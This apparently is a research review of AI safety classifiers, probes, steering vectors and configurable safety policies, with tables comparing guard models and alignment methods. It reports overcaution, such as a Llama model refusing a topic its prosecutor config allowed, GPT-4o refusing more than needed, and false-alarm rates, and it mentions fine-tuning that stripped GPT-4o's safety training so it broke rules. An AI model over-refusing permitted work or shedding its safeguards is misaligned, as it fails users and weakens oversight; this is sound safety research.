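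Expanding the list of hazards that Meta's Llama Guard models were built to detect improved their scores on some kinds of harm but not others. On categories from Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 29 for the first Llama Guard to 61 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 5 to 69. The score for hate speech, which every version was built to detect, was highest for the third version and slightly lower for the fourth. On the data protection rules, the score fell from 64 for Llama Guard 2 to 6 for Llama Guard 4.

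Some of these failures are differences of policy. A guard model with fixed categories may correctly find no match for a message that breaks a company's hiring rules, because its categories do not cover those rules. Some guard models address this by taking a written policy as input at run time. Kang and colleagues also had no control over the 19 models' training data. Their results show how well guard models perform on new policies and newly written texts, but the low scores may come from unfamiliar harms, different rules or an unfamiliar writing style. The eight areas do not include medicine or household safety.

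### Leaving out a kind of harm

A cleaner way to test transfer to a new harm is to keep the same dataset and remove one category from the training split. Islam and Surdeanu did this with LEG, a small guard model that classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the decision. They picked four WildGuardMix topics at random, removed every training example about them, and measured the retrained model's F1 on those topics.

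| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The model needed no examples for three of the four topics. This is evidence against a strong version of the 2022 claim, at least for obviously harmful requests.

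The drop for copyright may be larger than the F1 scores suggest. If each topic's test prompts are all unsafe, as WildGuardMix's labelling suggests, false alarms are impossible and precision is 1. Recall is then F1 / (2 − F1), so the model would have caught 77 per cent of the copyright prompts with full training and 45 per cent without it. Islam and Surdeanu call the 62.2 an F1 score in their table but accuracy in their text. If it is accuracy, the model without full training still missed almost four in ten copyright prompts.

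Copyright probably did worse because the remaining topics had little in common with it. When the researchers removed "false or misleading information", the training data still contained WildGuardMix's other misinformation category, about false claims that cause material harm. When they removed fraud, cyberattacks remained. But a request for the full text of a novel resembles none of the remaining topics and contains no alarming words. It is a violation because somebody owns the rights to the book. This dependence on a fact outside the request makes copyright closer to the grease-fire advice than the other three topics are.

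Another experiment by Islam and Surdeanu supports this explanation. They hid the words that LEG had marked as most suspicious and ran it again to test whether those words drove its decisions. Evidently they did. For the largest version, trained and tested on a dataset called AEGIS 2.0, F1 fell from 88 to 66 with one word hidden and to 38 with three. A detector that depends so heavily on one to three words should transfer best between harms that share such words, and dangerous advice often contains none of them.

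### Leaving out a dataset

Researchers more often test a detector on a dataset it was not trained on. The kinds of harm may be largely the same in both datasets, while the style of the prompts, the annotators' standards and the share of unsafe prompts all change. Islam and Surdeanu trained the same mid-sized version of LEG on each of three datasets and tested each trained model on all three. One of the datasets, ToxicChat, consists of real messages to a chatbot, fewer than 7 per cent of them unsafe.

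| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.6 | 75.6 | 67.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.1 | 86.9 | 55.3 |
| ToxicChat | 78.6 | 66.7 | 68.7 |

In five of the six cases, a model trained on a different dataset scored 4 to 20 points lower than the one trained on matching data. A new dataset therefore usually lowered the score more than a new kind of harm did for three of the four held-out topics. A lower score on an unfamiliar benchmark is not, by itself, evidence that the detector failed to recognise a new harm.

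In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. They used nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. In each round, they trained a probe on six benchmarks and tested it on the seventh.

Their simplest probe uses only averages. At each layer of the language model, h is the list of activations for the last token of the prompt, s is the average of such lists for safe training prompts, and u is the average for unsafe ones. The probe computes

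margin = ‖h − u‖ − ‖h − s‖

which is positive if the prompt lies closer to the safe average. Another probe fits a boundary that separates the safe and unsafe training prompts as well as possible. The full method uses both, together with a comparison to the nearest training prompts, and combines the results from all layers.

The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The three hard benchmarks are BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF.

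| Probe | All seven, included in training | All seven, held out | Three hard ones, included in training | Three hard ones, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| Fitted boundary only | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.825 |
| Full method | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.821 |

The comparison is approximate because the held-out figures are averaged over separate benchmarks, while the others come from mixed test sets. The full method was best on familiar benchmarks but slightly worse than the simple averages on hard benchmarks held out of its training. A closely fitted boundary probably reflects quirks of the training datasets as well as signs of danger.

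An AUROC above 0.8 doesn't show how well a probe works at the particular threshold a safety system needs. Sim and Park therefore also measured how many unsafe prompts the probes caught when 5 per cent of safe prompts raised a false alarm. The full method caught 75 per cent on the mixed test set of all seven benchmarks. On the held-out hard benchmarks, it caught 29 per cent, while the averages caught 38 per cent.

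These results concern new datasets. The seven benchmarks cover different harms, so a held-out benchmark may include harms that the other six lack. However, the design cannot separate the effect of new harms from the effect of differences in style or labelling.

More flexible probes may help with particular harms. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms for products of activations, so that with pairs the score becomes

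score = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where the z's are activations. The products let a probe respond to a combination without responding to either part alone, which a sum of separate danger points for babies and honey cannot do. For certain models and categories of harm, accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent over linear probes. Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested these probes on WildGuardMix, so the gain says nothing about transfer.

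### Safety training with few examples of a harm

Developers also train the assistant itself to refuse. Kumar and colleagues studied a common method, direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, training reduces

−log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy of it, β controls how far the model may move from that copy, and σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The formula's value falls when the safe answer gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

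Few pairs combined a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular dataset, had only picked the safer of two answers, so many of their choices were still unsafe (82 per cent, according to a model used as a judge). Annotators for another dataset had chosen the more helpful answer, so 87 per cent of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

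They took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with their earlier safety training removed, trained them, and tested them on three benchmarks of harmful requests. Thirty-nine per cent of the test prompts were in categories that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training prompts. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful response.

| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Standard training | Staged training |
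|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All other categories | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

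Harmful responses were almost twice as common in the rare categories under standard training. But the number of examples explains only part of this difference. The models never gave a harmful response about child sexual abuse, the rarest category, but gave one to more than a fifth of requests about illegal activity, one of the most common. Some harms are easier to recognise than others, and "illegal activity" is very broad.

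Staged training sorts the pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard and splits them into three stages. To rate the pairs, a program compares the untrained model's answer to each prompt with the safe and unsafe answers. A pair is easy if the model's answer is more similar to the safe one. Within a stage, harder pairs enter gradually, with about half of them available after a quarter of the steps and all of them at the end. After each stage, the newly trained model replaces the reference copy π₀.

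The staged method reduced harmful responses by 22 percentage points in the rare categories and by 12 in the others. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gain is largest where training examples are scarcest. But the rate of harmful responses fell by about three-quarters in both groups, so the rare categories remained almost as far behind in relative terms.

Even this comparison makes staged training look too effective on rare harms, because the other group includes a catch-all category of prompts that are not clearly harmful, on which the models did badly under both methods. Without that category, the category figures give the other group 13.8 per cent under standard training and 2.3 per cent under staged training, a relative reduction of 84 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the rare categories. Staged training clearly improved the results, but it did not close the gap between familiar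 and unfamiliar harms.

Unqualified professional advice is the category closest to covertly unsafe text, and it had the highest compliance rate after staged training, apart from the catch-all category. The test measures whether a model complies with problematic requests, so it does not show how often the model gives dangerous advice in reply to innocent ones.

The study mixes both kinds of transfer. The training data included some examples of the rare harms, though not many, and the test prompts came from new datasets. A simple classifier could tell training prompts from test prompts almost perfectly. The original releases of the same models, which kept their developers' safety training, already gave very few harmful responses on these benchmarks, so the percentages do not apply to the products people use.

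### What a longer list costs

Every added detector can also flag harmless text. Suppose a developer builds one detector for each of AILuminate's 12 hazards, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts. If their errors are independent, a harmless text passes all twelve with probability 0.99¹², or 0.886, so the system flags 11.4 per cent of harmless texts. With 400 detectors, one for each of Poly-Guard's risk categories, it would flag 98 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent with twelve detectors, each could wrongly flag only about 0.08 per cent.

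Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. They often share a base model and training data, and the same harmless prompt can trigger several of them. For example, both a violence detector and a cyberattack detector may have learned to associate the word "kill" with harm, so both could flag a question about how to kill a frozen program. The total false alarm rate for twelve detectors would range from 1 per cent, if they all flagged the same harmless texts, to 12 per cent, if their errors never overlapped. Correlation keeps false alarms down, but detectors with the same blind spots also miss the same harmful texts, so twelve of them offer less protection than twelve independent ones would.

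da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured the total directly. Their system has seven outputs, one for each merged category, and blocks a prompt if any of them exceeds its threshold. They ran several classifiers on 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones, and on 5,761 harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on Llama Guard 3's labels | 3.8% | 70.8% |
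| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 73.6% |
| DistilBERT, trained on the same labels | 10.3% | 77.1% |

If Llama Guard 3's seven outputs erred independently and equally often, its total error rate of 4.8 per cent would correspond to about 0.7 per cent for each output. The model still let through more than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

Rare hazards make the trade-off between catching harmful prompts and avoiding false alarms harder. Self-harm had only about 1,300 training examples, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave extra weight to examples from scarce categories. In a test with a very small classifier, removing this weighting lowered the false-alarm rate from 16.7 to 9.0 per cent, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 49 to 26 per cent and the F1 score for self-harm fell from 57 to 20. These results come from a single training run, though the differences are large.

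The choice of training data can matter more than the number of categories. The XSTest benchmark includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Islam and Surdeanu found that the mid-sized version of LEG wrongly flagged 40 per cent of these prompts after training on AEGIS 2.0, but only 5.6 per cent after training on WildGuardMix. For the largest version, the figures were 22 and 1.6 per cent. These prompts are meant to be confusing, so the rates for ordinary messages should be lower.

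Safety training of the assistant itself did not cause over-refusal on the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues' models refused at most 1.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts after standard training and at most 1.1 per cent after staged training, even though staged training cut harmful responses on the three other benchmarks from 23.5 to 9.9 per cent on average. However, XSTest mainly detects models that refuse harmless prompts because they contain alarming words, so a model that had begun refusing ordinary medical or legal questions could still do well on it.

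## 2022 to 2026: writing the constraint in words

Detectors and safety-trained models learn a new kind of harm from examples of it. Once language models could follow instructions, developers could instead write a rule for what the output may contain and give it to a model to read. The discriminator then estimates p(safe | x, r), where r is the text of the rule, instead of p(safe | x). A developer can change the constraint by editing r, without new labels or a new classifier. This would largely answer Mei and colleagues' objection if models can apply rules they never saw in training and recognise dangers the rule's writer did not anticipate.

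### Rules fixed in training and rules read at run time

Some methods use written rules only during training. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model to follow a single set of ethical principles. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) build rules into the reward score used in reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment, also from OpenAI, trains a model to recall safety specifications and reason about them before it answers, as described in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026). All three methods store the rules in the model's parameters, so every deployment gets the same ones. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) object in *Controllable Safety Alignment* that changing the constitution requires retraining the model.

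They propose safety configs instead, which describe in ordinary language what a model may and may not produce in one deployment. The config goes into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One model can serve many deployments, each with its own config.

Zhang and colleagues built a small benchmark, CoSApien, to show why deployments need different rules. It has five configs, drafted with professional red-teaming specialists (people who look for ways to make models misbehave), and 40 prompts for each. A game studio's config allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs. It allows insults based on nationality, for stories about wars between countries, but not on religion or race. A much stricter config, for a publisher of children's books in Arab and Islamic regions, bans alcohol, pork, smoking and same-sex couples from its stories. If characters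 "go for a drink", they must have coffee or juice.

Many of these rules concern law, taste or religion and have little to do with injury. A story about two mothers raising a child hurts nobody, but it breaks the publisher's rules. "Safe" here means only that the output follows the config. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that societies disagree about what safety includes and that someone has to decide whose values take priority. They would let only authorised people, such as a company's safety experts, write configs, and the model's provider would review each one. Ordinary users could never change the config.

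A simpler way to handle different national norms is to train a model on several policies and give each one a label. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) does this with one control token for an English-language safety policy and another for a Chinese one. The model's average safety scores were 97 per cent in English and 95 per cent in Chinese. These tokens work like the control codes in CTRL. They don't describe the policy, so they can only select one that the model has already learned. A config does describe the policy, so it could work for one that is new to the model.

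### Training a model to follow a config

Zhang and colleagues first tried putting the config into the prompt of an existing model, with or without worked examples, but this helped only a little. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused to discuss why a criminal might have chosen victims of one race, even though the config was for a public prosecutor's office and explicitly allowed the subject. They therefore developed a training method called CoSAlign.

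The method starts with about 40,000 prompts, some harmless and some risky. A program groups similar prompts, a language model summarises the risks in the largest groups, and the researchers edit these summaries into eight categories. These are financial crime, discrimination and verbal abuse, violence, illegal drugs, privacy violations, sexual misconduct, weapons, and "other harms".

Each training config allows a set of these categories and forbids the rest. Eight categories give 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, from none to all. Each set can be written with any of ten templates, which makes 2,560 possible configs. Training probably used far fewer, because the researchers held out drugs, weapons and sexual content to test the model on new configs. If no training config allowed any of these three, only 2⁵ = 32 sets, or 320 configs, remained.

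Every prompt then gets four configs, whose allowed risks overlap with the prompt's risks in different ways. For a prompt that involves both violence and a privacy violation, one config might allow no risks, another only violence, a third both risks plus fraud, and a fourth violence and fraud but not privacy violations. The model therefore can't learn to accept or refuse from the prompt alone.

Next, GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed write several responses to each prompt. A judge, also GPT-4o, lists the risk categories in every response and decides whether it addresses the request. The program then adds up an error score:

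error = 0.1 × (allowed risks) + 3 × (forbidden risks) + 1 if the response does not address the request

Suppose a config allows financial crime but not privacy violations, and a user asks how to steal someone's identity. A response that explains how to collect the victim's personal data contains one allowed and one forbidden risk, so its error is 3.1. A refusal is better, with an error of 1. The best response would deal with the financial side without revealing how to obtain personal data, for an error of 0.1. Because even allowed risks carry a small penalty, a response should include them only when necessary.

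The program built about 122,000 pairs, each matching a response that contains no forbidden risk with one that has a larger error. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the better responses, with the config as the system prompt, then trained it on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

### A score for helpfulness within the rules

Zhang and colleagues measure safety and helpfulness together, so that a model gains nothing by refusing everything. Each response gets a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, assigned without regard to the config, and a safety score f, which is 1 if the response follows the config and −1 if it doesn't. CoSA-Score combines the products h × f. The table shows the calculation for four invented responses.

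| Response | h | f | h × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer within the rules | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Partial answer within the rules | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Detailed answer that breaks the rules | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |

The products add up to 0.6, and their mean is 0.15. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper divides the sum by the number of configs but not by the number of prompts, so with a single config it would give 0.6 here. On their main test, which has 400 prompts per config, a score could reach 400. All the scores they report are below 1, so they are almost certainly means. Si and colleagues define the same score as a mean, with a range from −1 to 1.

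Under this score, one very helpful safe answer offsets one very helpful unsafe answer. A model that gives full, safe answers 90 per cent of the time and fully harmful ones 10 per cent of the time scores 0.8, while one that gives full, safe answers 70 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses scores only 0.7. This trade-off may suit a game studio that wants to avoid severed limbs, but it is far too lenient when the unsafe content is instructions for a weapon or dangerous doses of a medicine.

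### What CoSAlign achieved in 2024

The main test had five configs of the kinds used in training and three that allowed types of risk held out of training. The table shows CoSA-Scores and the share of responses that were helpful but violated the config.

| Model and method | Score, seen configs | Unsafe, seen configs | Score, unseen configs | Unsafe, unseen configs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, config in prompt | 0.182 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 2.9% |
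| The same with five examples | 0.217 | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o, config in prompt | 0.264 | 0.8% | 0.212 | 1.8% |
| Llama with CoSAlign, fine-tuning only | 0.238 | 17.2% | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| Llama with full CoSAlign | 0.408 | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |

CoSAlign roughly doubled the scores that Llama reached with five examples, and most of the gain carried over to the unseen configs. On those configs, the share of answers that were helpful and followed the config rose from 20 to 43 per cent, but the share that broke the rules also rose, from 3 to 8 per cent. GPT-4o broke the rules much less often than the trained Llama but had a lower CoSA-Score because it refused more.

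The unseen configs are also only partly new. They concern drugs, weapons and sexual content, which Llama's original safety training had very probably covered, and each config defined the risk it allowed. The result is good evidence that a model can follow new permissions, but weaker evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar risks.

Forbidden content was most common in the "other harms" category, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is because the category covers rare and distinct risks. Covertly unsafe advice, such as a well-meant tip about a grease fire, would probably belong there too, because their definition of violence requires an intention to injure and no other named category fits. "Other harms" is defined only as harmful content that the other categories leave out, so including this definition in a config gives a model no description of what to look for.

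On CoSApien, Llama with CoSAlign scored 0.597, and 8 per cent of its responses were helpful but unsafe. A differently trained version of Llama with five examples scored 0.363, and 24 per cent of its responses were helpful but unsafe. Both did worst on prompts that combined an allowed request with a forbidden one, such as a battle scene with racist jokes. Only one person rated the responses, and only 21 of the 200 prompts combined requests in this way.

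These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models follow configs much better without special training. When Si and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on CoSApien, it scored 0.974 on most of the prompts that the configs allow. Its overall average was 0.648, which isn't directly comparable with the 2024 scores because Si and colleagues left out the mixed prompts and used automatic judges.

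### Combining fixed and adjustable rules

Anyone who can rewrite all of a deployment's safety rules can also remove the important ones. Si and colleagues therefore divide the rules between two policies in their system, PACT. A global policy, learned in training, covers risks such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. A user policy, read at run time, adds other risks and assigns one of three actions to each: comply, refuse, or guide the user towards a safe alternative. The global policy allows only refusal or guidance.

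PACT first checks a request against the global policy. If the request matches, PACT follows that policy without checking the user policy. Otherwise it looks for a matching risk in the user policy, selects the action listed for that risk and writes the response. A medical chatbot could therefore discuss how morphine relieves pain but refuse to explain how to make fentanyl at home. The model writes out each decision before it answers, so a developer can see whether an error came from the classification, the choice of action or the response itself.

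Si and colleagues trained PACT from Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, and tested it on 5,361 requests about five risks absent from its training. For each request, the user policy required the models either to comply or to guide the user elsewhere. PACT had an average CoSA-Score of 0.557, compared with 0.425 for gpt-oss-20b, the next best model. All of this advantage came from requests that the policy allowed, where PACT scored 0.885 and gpt-oss-20b 0.541. PACT did worse than gpt-oss-20b on requests where it should have guided the user elsewhere, scoring 0.228 compared with 0.309.

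Writing out the decisions made a large difference. A version of PACT that reasoned in the usual way, without naming the risk and the action, averaged only 0.234 on the same test. This model, at least, needed an explicit step to connect the rule in the prompt to the request.

Si and colleagues also compared two settings of the global policy on public benchmarks made up mostly of harmful requests. When PACT was set to refuse, 1.6 per cent of its responses were unsafe. When it was set to offer guidance instead, 4.1 per cent were unsafe, but average helpfulness rose from 0.169 to 0.259 and CoSA-Score from 0.140 to 0.201. Si and colleagues prefer the second setting. Guidance is more useful than a bare refusal to someone with a legitimate need, but this setting produced about two and a half times as many unsafe responses, on requests that the global policy treats as critical.

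The PACT paper describes the global policy as impossible to override, but the model has learned to apply it and can fail, as with any learned behaviour. Among requests that triggered the policy, 99.4 per cent of PACT's responses were safe on the paper's own test and 83.3 per cent were safe on CoSApien, where few requests triggered it. An early mistake also affects every later step, since a request that PACT wrongly clears under the global policy goes on to the user policy, which may allow it.

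### Guard models that read a policy

A guard model can also take its rules at run time, as a written policy supplied with the text it judges. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025, and DynaGuard is an academic counterpart for user-defined policies. In principle, this approach solves a problem that Kang and colleagues found in guard models with fixed categories, which missed many violations of rules outside those categories.

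A model's ability to read one kind of policy transfers only partly to another. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on two benchmarks and reported F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. DynaBench pairs a policy with a conversation, while PolicyGuardBench pairs a policy with the log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools.

| Model | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench |
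|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 13.2 | 59.5 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| UniGuard (0.6B) | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| UniGuard (0.6B), trained with policies | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| UniGuard (8B) | 75.0 | 65.8 |

Although DynaGuard is meant for new policies, it did no better than Llama Guard 3 on the agents' logs. PolicyGuard, which was built for such logs, did far better than either.

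Pham and colleagues made UniGuard by training Qwen3Guard on 1,000 safety cases. They presented each case in several formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, and trained the model to represent these versions similarly. The training data contained no external policies, yet the F1 score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 4 to 65, so the unfamiliar format probably caused much of Qwen3Guard's failure there. A detector that flags almost everything can also get a fairly high F1, so 65 may be less impressive than it seems.

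Pham and colleagues then added training examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but its score on DynaBench rose only from 74.93 to 75.32, and its score on ATBench, a third benchmark of agents' logs, only from 66.40 to 66.54. The added examples helped the model apply the policies in one collection but hardly improved its ability to apply written policies in general.

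A greater variety of rules may help more. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose two new rules for each conversation, one that the last response would break and one that it would not. A program added these rules to the original config or left them out, dropped some of the existing rules and worked out the new label. The same response could therefore be labelled safe under one config and unsafe under another.

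They also produced stricter and looser versions of existing rules. For example, a strict rule on violence might ban all gore, while a looser one might ban only severed body parts. Anything that breaks the looser rule should also break the strict one, but a model acting as judge did not always flag fewer conversations under the looser rule. The researchers therefore kept a pair of rules only if they could be confident that at least 95 per cent of the conversations flagged under the looser rule were also flagged under the strict one.

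The resulting model scored 94.6 on CoSApien and 75.8 on DynaBench, neither of which was in its training data. Without the invented rules, the scores fell to 81.5 and 69.2. Pham and colleagues' policies all came from one collection, which may be why they helped so little elsewhere. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In the same tests, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 66.4 on DynaBench, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model more than a year older, scored 73.4. Jiang and colleagues think Llama did well because DynaBench's policies resemble general instructions. They shortened the longest policies to their 20 most relevant rules, which may have affected some models more than others.

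Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer deletes a rule. Given the full config, their model flagged 84 per cent of responses that broke exactly one rule. It still flagged about 72 per cent when they removed that rule, but about 14 per cent when they replaced it with one that explicitly allowed the content. Without a rule, the model evidently falls back on what it learned about harm in training, which an explicit permission mostly overrides.

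This is a fault for a developer who wants precise control, but it could be useful for safety, because a model that flags only what its config lists will miss any danger that the config's author forgot. However, the content the model still flagged belonged to categories from its training data, so the test is not evidence that it would notice unfamiliar dangers.

### Whether a rule supplies the knowledge to apply it

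A written rule can cover a wide domain without supplying the facts needed to apply it. For example, "Do not give advice that could injure the reader" covers grease fires, copper vessels and drug interactions, but it doesn't state that water spreads burning oil or that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together. This gap is the main objection to treating configs as an answer to Mei and colleagues.

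The children's publisher's config forbids references to pork and gelatin. A scene in which children toast marshmallows mentions neither, so a model has to know that marshmallows usually contain gelatin to apply the rule. Most of the other rules in the published configs don't require such knowledge because the text explicitly mentions the forbidden thing, such as a cigarette, a bar or a severed arm. A high score on CoSApien is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle covertly unsafe text.

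One remedy is to write the facts into the config. A company that sells kitchen equipment could add that nobody should pour water on burning oil, and it would probably think of most of the relevant dangers. For a general assistant, the list of dangerous combinations would be endless. A config can more realistically supply facts about the readers, which the older control methods left out. The publisher's config gives its readers' ages, from 5 to 16, and a clinic's could state that its patients take blood thinners, though the model would still have to infer what is unsafe for them.

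The more promising reply is that large models already have much of the knowledge, and a rule only has to make them use it. Some results on covertly unsafe advice support this. For instance, Qwen3-14B recognised most of the dangerous prescriptions in Khosravi and colleagues' test before any special training. The sentiment and toxicity classifiers behind the older control methods lacked comparable factual knowledge.

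In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that written guidelines can bring out abilities a model already has. They wrote eleven general principles with the help of a philosophy professor, drawing on John Stuart Mill's view that only harm to others justifies restricting a person's freedom. GPT-5.4 turned these principles into specific guidelines for each kind of harm. A model then used the guidelines to remove the harmful details from a sensitive question while keeping the legitimate need. It revised its own original answer using the rewritten question as a guide.

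A judge model compared the revised answers with the originals. On one set of sensitive questions, it rated Qwen3.5 27B's revisions more helpful in 70 per cent of cases and less helpful in 4 per cent. It almost never rated the two versions differently on harmfulness. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, got worse, with 23 per cent of its revisions rated more helpful and 55 per cent less helpful. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that it could not work with both questions and the earlier answer at once.

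They then trained each model on its own revised answers that the judge preferred, so that it could produce such answers directly. The results were competitive with training on answers from a much larger model. PACT gives similar evidence, since Qwen3-8B wrote all the safety labels and responses for its own training. In both cases, the model wrote its training data to meet a written policy.

But these experiments use requests that look sensitive, such as questions about drugs or self-harm, and the model has to remove the harmful part and answer the rest. Covertly unsafe advice is given in response to innocent questions, which give the model no cue to look for danger. The judge in *SHARD* would also need the relevant fact to detect a harmful answer, and its harmfulness comparisons matched the majority of human raters only 82 per cent of the time.

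Larger models don't always apply rules better. The 8-billion-parameter version of UniGuard was barely better than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on any of the three benchmarks. In *SHARD*, revision helped Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions but less on the other. These tests may depend more on careful reading than on world knowledge, in which case a larger model's extra knowledge would make little difference.

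A model can also understand a written rule and still break it. When Zhang and colleagues used further training to undo GPT-4o's safety training, its general ability to follow instructions hardly changed, and it must still have been able to recognise violence and fraud. But with the config in its prompt, 24 per cent of its responses under seen configs and 29 per cent under unseen ones were helpful but broke the rules. The further training had taught it to comply with requests, and a written rule did not reliably override that.

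An experiment could test whether a model lacks the relevant facts or fails to use them. The model would answer innocent questions on many subjects under three conditions: with no safety rule, with a general rule against dangerous advice, and with that rule plus the fact that matters for each question. If the general rule alone removed most of the danger, the model must already contain the facts. If most of the danger disappeared only when the facts were supplied, the objection would stand. CoSApien can't distinguish these cases because its configs specify the content that a model should allow or avoid.

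## 2024 to 2026: whether models represent harm as one thing or many

Mei and colleagues saw no common pattern in the wording of covertly unsafe text, but a language model's activations might still share one. If every kind of harm changed the activations in the same way, developers could detect or suppress that one change without writing a rule or collecting examples for each hazard. They would still have to handle the many hazards separately if each kind of harm had its own pattern.

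### Directions in a model's activations

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama models with 8 billion parameters have 32 layers, and each layer produces about 4,000 numbers per token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with about 4,000 dimensions and look for a direction in that space that separates harmful text from harmless text.

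The simplest method is a difference of means. A program runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the activations h at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then v is (2, −1). To score a new prompt, the program multiplies its activations by the numbers in v and adds the results. A prompt at (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The point halfway between the averages scores 2.5, so the prompt lies on the harmful side.

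A linear probe instead learns its direction, which is its list of weights, from labelled examples. Sim and Park used probes to detect unsafe prompts, but researchers can also compare probes for different harms to see whether they find the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They add a multiple of v while the model is writing:

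h ← h + α × v

A direction used this way is a steering vector. A positive α should make the model treat the text as more harmful, and a negative α as less harmful. The vector stays the same throughout generation, so using it adds almost no computation, unlike PPLM's repeated gradient steps.

### A vector for each hazard

Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, made a separate steering vector for each category of harm. They subtracted the average activations for unsafe text from those for safe text, so adding the vector should make the output safer. Their main dataset, CatQA, has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories, of which they used three. GPT-4 wrote a harmless question on the same topic as each harmful one. In a second version, the harmless examples were generic instructions from the Alpaca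 dataset.

GPT-4 judged whether the answers were safe. A reward model trained to predict human ratings scored their coherence, usually from 0 to 4. The table shows the best result for each category.

| Model and category | Unsafe answers without steering | Unsafe, matched examples | Change in coherence | Unsafe, generic examples | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, adult content | 70% | 60% | −0.03 | 60% | −0.06 |
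| Llama 2 7B, hate and violence | 80% | 65% | −0.10 | 0% | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B, physical harm | 80% | 55% | −0.10 | 0% | −0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B, adult content | 87.5% | 0% | −1.01 | 0% | +0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, hate and violence | 92.5% | 0% | −1.10 | 0% | −0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, physical harm | 80% | 0% | −0.97 | 0% | −0.46 |

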